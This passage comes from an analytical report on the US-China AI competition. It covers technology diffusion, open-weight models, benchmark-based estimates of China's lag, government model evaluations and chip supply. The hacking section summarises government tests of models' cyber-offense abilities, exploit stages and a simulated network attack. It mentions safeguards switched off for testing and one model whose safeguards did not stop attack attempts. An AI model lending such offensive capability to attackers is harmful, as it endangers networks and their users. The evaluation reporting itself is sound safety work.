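America could also use those eight years to build power stations. Even if the delays at PJM don't improve, one whose developer applied in 2026 could be running by about 2034. Congress or the states might shorten the wait, while China can't be sure of mastering the most advanced chip-making by any given date.

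When transformative AI arrives may depend on who is ahead. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic expects, transformative AI will come sooner, and China will have less time to build its own chip industry. If the speed-up fades because the remaining research problems are harder, or because American companies can't get enough electricity, China will have longer to catch up.

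## The case that widespread use matters more than the best model

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 scores put China well behind America, disagrees with the assumption in both cases so far that the country with the best models will gain the most from AI. He thinks a technology like AI makes a country powerful when ordinary businesses across the country use it, which takes decades. Ding has long thought that China is weak at spreading new technology, though people often use his idea to argue that China is winning, because its companies give away cheap models and its government wants every industry to adopt them.

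### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. According to *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024), these technologies keep improving, come to be used in many industries, and need further inventions in each industry before they become productive. As a result, their diffusion, or spread through the economy, is slow. For example, factory owners had to reorganise production to get the most from electricity, and American productivity rose only about four decades after the first electric dynamo.

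One of Ding's main historical cases is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. America was better than Britain or Germany at using machine tools, which can shape metal parts so precisely that they are interchangeable. These tools spread through almost every branch of American industry, and Ding thinks this was a key reason the American economy grew faster, even though the country didn't dominate the period's great inventions in electricity and chemicals.

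Ding explains such differences mainly by education. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, he said that several advanced economies competed over the breakthroughs in each industrial revolution, and that the winner was the one that trained enough engineers to use them everywhere. He described this as building channels between a country's "Silicon Valleys and their Iowa Cities".

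The theory rests on only a few cases, and in those cases rival countries could get hold of the new technology. That may not be true of AI if companies keep their best models for their own research, as Anthropic has done with some of its models.

### Ding's doubts about China

Most of Ding's evidence on China is unfavorable. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States and ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology, 67 places lower.

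In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a commission that advises the US Congress that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by how widely it uses new technology. He partly blames the Chinese government for this. Its internet controls make it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services, and its censorship rules are a poor fit for chatbots that can write about anything. Many universities also lack the computers to give students practice in developing AI.

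Several of these figures predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of China's poor past record than of how it is doing now. Ding also worries about his own country. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, partly reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the Trump administration had done much more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to help it.

### The case that China is ahead in use

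Others who think widespread use matters most put China ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, citing its use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

The Chinese government wants AI to be widely used. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar tools to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). But these are targets, and Qian warns that foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Parts of the plan are also vague. Sheehan points out in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that it calls for AI in philosophy research and for "providing spiritual comfort and companionship".

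*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that heard Ding's testimony, explains how wide use might build on itself. In the first loop, which is digital, a company releases a model's weights, other developers adapt the model and publish their versions, and everyone can build on the results. For example, ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to caption videos. In late 2025, ByteDance's version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

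The second loop is in factories. A manufacturer installs a small model, perhaps to spot faulty products, and uses data from the production line to improve it. Luong thinks small models like this may matter more to industry than frontier models, and they don't need the advanced chips that American export controls keep from China.

There is less evidence for the factory loop. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This doesn't show that the data improved a model anyone else could use. Zhipu's Tang Jie complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

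China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, which gives it more places to try AI in physical work. But many industrial robots just repeat programmed movements, so the number installed is a better measure of automation than of AI. Ding counted robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. China has so many factories that it can install the most robots even if many businesses are slow to adopt them.

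More of the robots may use AI in future. China Innovation Watch reports that robotics received 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva says she thinks AI starts to matter economically when it becomes unremarkable. She describes a mundane use on a pig farm in Hebei, where a robot finds the right spot near a pig's tail and vaccinates the animal, with a success rate of 93.3% in tests.

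### Who uses Chinese open-weight models?

The strongest evidence for China is the popularity of its open-weight models. The download figures below come from a Stanford study, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* takes the figure for adapted models from a project that promotes American open models. The token ranking comes from *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026).

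| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Closed models, and whether anyone used the download |
| New adaptations of open models, February 2026 | 69% based on Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024 | How many people use the adapted models |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, late July 2026 | Top three models all Chinese, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with 9.77 trillion | Customers who buy elsewhere, and what they paid |

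Hugging Face's figures also leave out much of the use inside China, where the government restricts access to the site. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and a bank that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in its figures. Together, these measures show that developers who want an open model usually choose a Chinese one, but they don't show that most AI users choose Chinese models.

They don't measure diffusion in Ding's sense either, which is how widely a country's own economy uses AI. Luong notes that Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers. If this makes Airbnb more productive, most of the benefit goes to an American company. Japan's Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek's V3, and Singapore built its flagship model on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China may gain influence when other countries depend on its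 models, but those countries get much of the economic benefit.

### Why Chinese developers release their weights

Chinese developers release their models openly partly for commercial reasons. Luong says that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, so developers have less to lose by giving it away. A popular release can also make a start-up known to investors, customers and potential staff. Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* adds that academics who join such a company can earn industry salaries and still share their research, while outside developers help improve the models. Competition then pushes others to follow. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

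Releasing the weights also helps a company that is short of chips, because people who download the model run it on their own chips. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand brought the company close to the limit of its computing capacity within 48 hours, according to Choyleva.

Some researchers also believe in openness for its own sake. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI. He said he was staying at DeepSeek partly because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

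Open models have suited the Chinese government too, because they spread abroad without an export licence and reduce China's dependence on foreign software. This could change as the models become more capable. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. Companies abroad could keep using the versions they already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

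### How many people use AI?

Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of people in the United States and 16.3% in China used AI in the second half of 2025. Luong, who cites these figures, notes that Microsoft had weaker data for China.

The Chinese figure may well be too low by now. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If nearly all of them are in China, about 27% of the population uses this one company's product. Some of the difference may be growth since 2025, and companies can count the same person more than once. Even so, Microsoft's figures don't reliably show that America is far ahead.

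American products have more users worldwide. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as Doubao has in a month. A RAND study that Luong cites found that American models received 93% of website visits to leading American and Chinese models in August 2025. These figures exclude people who use a phone app or run an open model themselves, so they probably understate Chinese use.

The evidence on Britain is thinner. In April 2024, the Reuters Institute surveyed six countries, including Britain and the United States, and found that many people had used generative AI only once or twice. Just 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily. The survey is too old to show which country is ahead now, but it shows why counting everyone who has tried AI can mislead. Such a count would include an employee who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a factory that has reorganised its production around AI equally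 as users.

Productivity would be the best test of Ding's theory. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says that the gains needed to justify America's huge investment in AI haven't yet appeared in the economy as a whole. If Ding is right that diffusion takes decades, their absence isn't surprising, and it is too early to say that either country has won.

### Does wide use help a country build transformative AI?

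Wide use could help China build better models if it brought in enough money, but open-weight models earn little because anyone can run them without paying the developer. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that China therefore has to make its models cheap to train.

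Low prices also limit what developers earn when they run the models themselves. Choyleva cites tests in which DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost an average of $0.03 per test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $3.16, about 105 times as much. American companies can spend the revenue from their higher prices on chips and learn from their customers which tasks their models still fail at. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computers gets no fee and learns much less.

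Cheap models could still hurt the American companies by taking their customers. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Todd's revenue figures showed little sign of this, with the American companies growing faster each year.

Outside developers probably help China more than revenue from open models does. Chinese companies can build on each other's models without each paying for the same pre-training, which is especially useful when chips are scarce. But American companies can use these models too. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in post-training its model Inkling. The leading American laboratories can also study what Chinese companies publish while keeping most of their own methods secret. Sharing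 may therefore help China stay close to the frontier, but it is less likely to put China ahead.

Factory data probably does little to improve the skills that matter most in AI research, such as programming. It would matter more if transformative AI has to do physical work, as it probably would to pass Karnofsky's test of doing most jobs. The draft of China's latest five-year plan includes robotics among its routes to general AI, and Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist, argues that language models must interact with the physical world to understand how it works. If he is right, China's factories could become an advantage. But if AI can automate research first, an American laboratory might reach transformative AI without such factories and then use that AI to design better robots.

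Ding's theory can hold even if wide use doesn't produce better models, because by Karnofsky's definition AI isn't transformative until people use it. If businesses take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, a country that is six months behind has time to copy the best models, and its workers' skills will matter more than the delay. But very capable AI might do much of the reorganising and retraining that adoption requires. In that case, the country that builds it first could also be the first to use it widely.

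## How far Chinese models are behind

In 2026, published estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones ranged from "effectively closed" to as much as 12 months. The testers disagree less than this range suggests. Some report the gap as a percentage of a score and others report it in months, and the same gap can be 3% by one measure and more than four months by the other. They also test different skills and compare different models. Each big release changes the result, so two careful estimates from the same season can differ by several months.

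### What a gap of 2.7% means

The phrase "effectively closed" came from Stanford's AI Index, which used ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

That percentage is meaningless, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. The models and the votes would be the same. Only the difference between two ratings carries information, and the rating formula turns it into a chance of winning:

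1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So the American model should win about 56% of its comparisons with the Chinese one, against 50% if the two were equal. "Effectively closed" fairly describes the gap Arena's users notice. But people often ask questions that either model can answer well, and votes on those questions provide little evidence of how the models compare on long or difficult work.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3% on October 5, down from 9% in May, has a different problem. Judging by The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), it comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. LiveBench's scores have a real zero, so a percentage makes some sense. But when both models get most of the questions right, a small percentage difference in score can mean a larger percentage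 difference in points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Less than eight weeks later, another index showed a far larger gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Comparing this 28% gap with the LiveBench gap in October would overstate how much ground China had lost. Anthropic had released a stronger model, but the index also uses different tests from LiveBench, and Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

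### From points to months

A lag in months is easier to interpret, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient way to get one because it puts models from several years on one scale. Epoch AI collects results from many benchmarks and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from how well different models do on it. Results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general ability. The zero is arbitrary here too, since Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

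The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That pace turns a gap in points into a gap in time. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it scored 157.33, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.48:

(162.48 − 157.33) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.4 months

K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, measured by when American models first reached its level. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. K3 was about 3% behind if we divide the score gap by K3's own score, as Stanford did with Arena's ratings.

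All these figures are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. American models passed the bottom of that range around December 2025 and the top by late April 2026, so K3's lag could have been between about three and seven months, even if the American scores were exactly right. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. It gave DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 points in an earlier edition and 146.5 in its September 2026 data, a change equivalent to about a month and a half.

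The two ways of counting months can also disagree, particularly just after a big release. On April 20, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points behind the leader, or 6.5 months at the usual pace. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or 9.2 months. Yet American models had first reached K2.6's level only five or six months before. The look-up method is therefore probably better, although the lag it measures grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out. K3 was still the best Chinese model in the data Epoch used on September 1, and by then its lag had grown to between six and seven months.

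That may be why several later estimates are longer than K3's 4.4 months. 80,000 Hours wrote that China's best models did about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 still scored slightly below GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost 14 months earlier. It was narrowest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 outscored OpenAI's first two reasoning models, released only four months earlier.

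Epoch AI also reports a shorter gap, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with America. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average. People often use this as a figure for China because the leading open models were mostly Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese models whose weights aren't public, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Four months also seems too short for 8 points, since a gain of that size takes about seven months at 14 points a year. The likely explanation is that American progress was unusually fast that winter. Between mid-November and late April the best score rose at about 20 points a year, so 8 points took less than five months.

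On November 4, 2026, Epoch replaced the statistical method behind the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the new method as a Bayesian model that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside attempt to build a similar index, explains that the old approach looked for the single best value for each model's ability, while a Bayesian one produces a range of plausible values, which can be used to estimate how likely it is that one model is better than another. Because the method changed, it isn't safe to subtract a score published in December from one published in August.

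No statistical method removes two other problems. The first is that equal gaps on the ECI may not represent equal differences in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A 5-point gap in 2026 may therefore mean more or less than a 5-point gap did in 2024. The second is that as models improve, benchmarks become too easy to show the differences between them. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that if we know only that a model scores 50% on one very hard mathematics test, we can place it on the ECI to within 0.75 points. If it scores 95%, the margin is 4 points, or more than three months of progress.

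### Government tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a longer lag than most. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. It ran the model on servers it rented, using nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

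To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability and every task a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

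DeepSeek's results looked much better. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models that were two months old. DeepSeek itself was more modest than its benchmarks and estimated a lag of three to six months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them to make V4 look bad. Some of its results show where the difference comes from:

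| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
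| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 in the mathematics contest but scored 55% lower in the hacking challenges. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, made up two-fifths of its overall result. Giving most of the weight to mathematics and science would have produced a shorter lag.

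V4 Pro may have done poorly on PortBench because DeepSeek had tuned it to well-known tests, which wouldn't help on a private test. CAISI's results only weakly support this explanation. V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the private software test than on the public one, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 32 points lower. OpenAI may have tuned its model too, but it is at least as likely that PortBench is harder, and that hard tests show differences between strong and weaker models that easy tests don't.

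Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier two months later. The company claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than a month old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

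CAISI isn't a neutral tester, because the White House's AI plan instructed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and it says that it helps to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". This could bias its results in either direction, because low scores for Chinese models make American companies look better and high scores strengthen the case for export controls. Epoch has no such duty, so its scores are a useful check. It scored V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5, which matches CAISI's finding. It scored GLM-5.2 at 152.0, below GPT-5.2's 153.3, so CAISI rated the Chinese model slightly more generously. The two disagreed more about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking of November 2025. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, while Epoch's index put it 6.5 points above V3.1, or about half a year's progress.

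There is no consistent sign, then, that CAISI underrates Chinese models. Politics may have more effect on which results are published and when. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't make up their minds.

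When CAISI tested V4 Pro, it also had no score for Kimi K2.6, which was probably China's best model at the time. K2.6 came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 1.8 points higher on Epoch's index. Using K2.6 instead of V4 Pro cuts the look-up method's estimate of China's lag in late April from at least eight and a half months to about six. Epoch's intervals for the two models overlap, so K2.6 may not have been better, but an estimate of a national lag shouldn't depend this much on which company's model the tester chooses.

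### Hacking ability

Governments pay special attention to hacking, or "cyber", because a model that can break into networks is dangerous whoever built it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, AISI found that the gap had shrunk during the year. AISI singled out GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the recent open models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model was similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

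The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 performed significantly below the best American models on two tests, but did not estimate its lag in months.

The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

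The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest publicly released American models. Real networks are harder to attack because people and software defend them.

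These results fit AISI's finding that the gap is shrinking, since K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which came out a month earlier. But they also show that an average can mislead. K3 was only four or five months behind on the overall ECI, and it scored a fairly respectable 32% on ExploitBench without once achieving what makes an exploit most dangerous.

The institutes switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which normally blocks many such requests, to measure the most the models could do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore overstate how much help with hacking the public can get from the American models, and a criminal might find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

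Comparisons of publicly available models probably understate the American lead, because American companies withhold some of their best models from public release. CAISI's July assessment included one of these, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench. The best publicly released model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%. Chinese companies may also withhold models, but there is much less evidence that they do.

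### The estimates by date

The table lists the main estimates in order and adds two that cover a wide range of tests or models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, estimated in September that open-weight models were 3 to 6 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

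| Date | Estimate | Gap | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Ends before the 2026 models |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | 4 months, or 8 points | Not a comparison of countries |
| March 2026 | Stanford, from Arena ratings | 2.7%, or a 56% win rate | Measures what users prefer |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, on its V4 models | 3 to 6 months | The developer's own estimate |
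| May 1, 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Perhaps not China's best model |
| July 8, 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | US government tester |
| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3, from Epoch AI's scores | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Taken on the day of a strong Chinese release |
| July 23, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 in hacking | 17 steps against 28.5 | Few tests, one skill |
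| September 2026 | Mozilla, open-weight models | 3 to 6 months | Second-hand, and not a comparison of countries |
| September 2026 | Center for a New American Security, from Huxiu | 3 to 12 months | Second-hand, and very wide |
| October 5, 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, from The Business Times | 3% | Apparently one benchmark, near its ceiling |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Released models only |
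| Late November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, from Tom's Hardware | 47 points against 65 | The company had just changed its tests |
| Late November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | A projection |

The nine-month figure at the bottom is a guess about the future gap. Tom's Hardware reasoned that Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips abroad and that American companies were making their models harder to distil, so a lag of three to six months might grow to nine. The large gap on Artificial Analysis' index is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the lag has reached nine months.

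My best guess is that released Chinese models are about six months behind in late 2026, and I would be surprised if the gap were under three months or over ten.

### How long would it take to catch up?

A lag of six months doesn't mean that China will draw level in six months. It says how long ago American models were where Chinese models are now, and by the time Chinese models reach today's American level, the American ones will have moved on. The time to catch up depends on how much faster China is improving:

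time to catch up = gap in points ÷ (Chinese points a year − American points a year)

If Chinese and American models improve at the same pace, China never catches up, however short the lag is. If American models gain 14 points a year and Chinese models gain 18, K3's gap of 5.15 points would close in about 15 months.

Nobody can say with much confidence what the difference in pace is. Epoch's scores for 2026 give three very different answers, depending on the dates one picks. From late January to mid-May the gap grew from 6.9 points to 8.2, and on that trend China would never catch up. From late January to mid-July it shrank to 5.2 points, which would put China level around the end of 2027. The trend from mid-May to mid-July alone would have put China level in late October 2026, but it had not caught up by mid-November, when Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra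 were at the top of the index.

This may be partly why people keep describing China as about to catch up. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators kept saying that China was "narrowing the gap". Both can be true for a few months at a time, because a strong Chinese release narrows the gap until the next American one widens it again.

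The lag is more useful for estimating how long America could stop before China caught up. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. Dario Amodei has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If American progress had stopped the day Moonshot released K3 and China had kept improving by 14 points a year, China would have reached Claude Fable 5's level in 4.4 months. This assumes Chinese developers could have kept up their pace without new American models to learn from.

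## Chips and computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Chinese companies have much more computing power than Huawei supplies, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop most of the renting, so China may soon depend more on chips it makes itself.

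### The supply chain

No country makes leading AI chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then packages the chip by mounting the processor and the memory side by side and joining them with thousands of tiny wires.

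China has companies at nearly every step. The comparison below draws mainly on a study of Huawei's plans by Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers for American chips | Chinese companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu | Chips three to four years behind, with less mature software |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | None yet | Probably no working equivalent until after 2030 |
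| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | About half as many transistors in the same area |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | About two generations behind, and in small quantities |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | A relative strength |

China's lack of advanced lithography machines causes many of its other chipmaking problems. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's best machines to China since 2019, so SMIC has to print its finest circuits in several passes on older machines. This is slower and more expensive, and more of the chips come out faulty. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's at a similar level of technology.

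Faults matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of working chips shrinks exponentially with their area:

share that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone chips working leaves only 12% of 800 mm² AI processors working. Huawei seems to have responded by making its processors from smaller pieces of silicon. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of about 665 mm² each, and the 2026 Ascend 950 contains two of about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that change would raise the share of working pieces from about 18% to 35%.

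The 910C's smaller successor is also slower by some measures, probably because Huawei didn't make the 910C on its own. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, and the memory was Korean. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei obtained about three million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the export controls. Some of China's apparent progress in chips up to 2025 therefore came from Taiwanese manufacturing.

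### Huawei against Nvidia in 2026

Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, about four times as many. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Epoch measures the combined computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's expected production equals 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's equals 23 million.

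- Nvidia makes 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9 times as many chips.
- An average Nvidia chip is worth 23 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 3.9 H100s, and an average Huawei chip 0.88 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.59, so Nvidia's are about 6.6 times as powerful.
- The two advantages multiply: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26.

Epoch rounds this to 25. Huawei's share could be as high as 6% at the edge of Epoch's range of uncertainty.

The next table shows where the memory in those 1.5 million chips comes from. The chip counts are Epoch's, and the last two columns are calculated from the chips' stated speeds.

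| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from CXMT | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | | 870,000 |

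The total is close to Epoch's figure of 880,000. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half have no HBM, which makes them much worse at producing long answers, because that requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory. Huawei sells these chips for reading the user's prompt, an earlier stage that needs more arithmetic and less fetching.

H100-equivalents measure only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, and Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their rating implies. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has been used and debugged for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

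Huawei looks more competitive on memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic when a company runs models for customers. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but Nvidia's offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

Linking many weak chips into one system helps, but it is expensive. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Each CloudMatrix costs about $8 million and uses chips that Huawei then can't sell to other customers.

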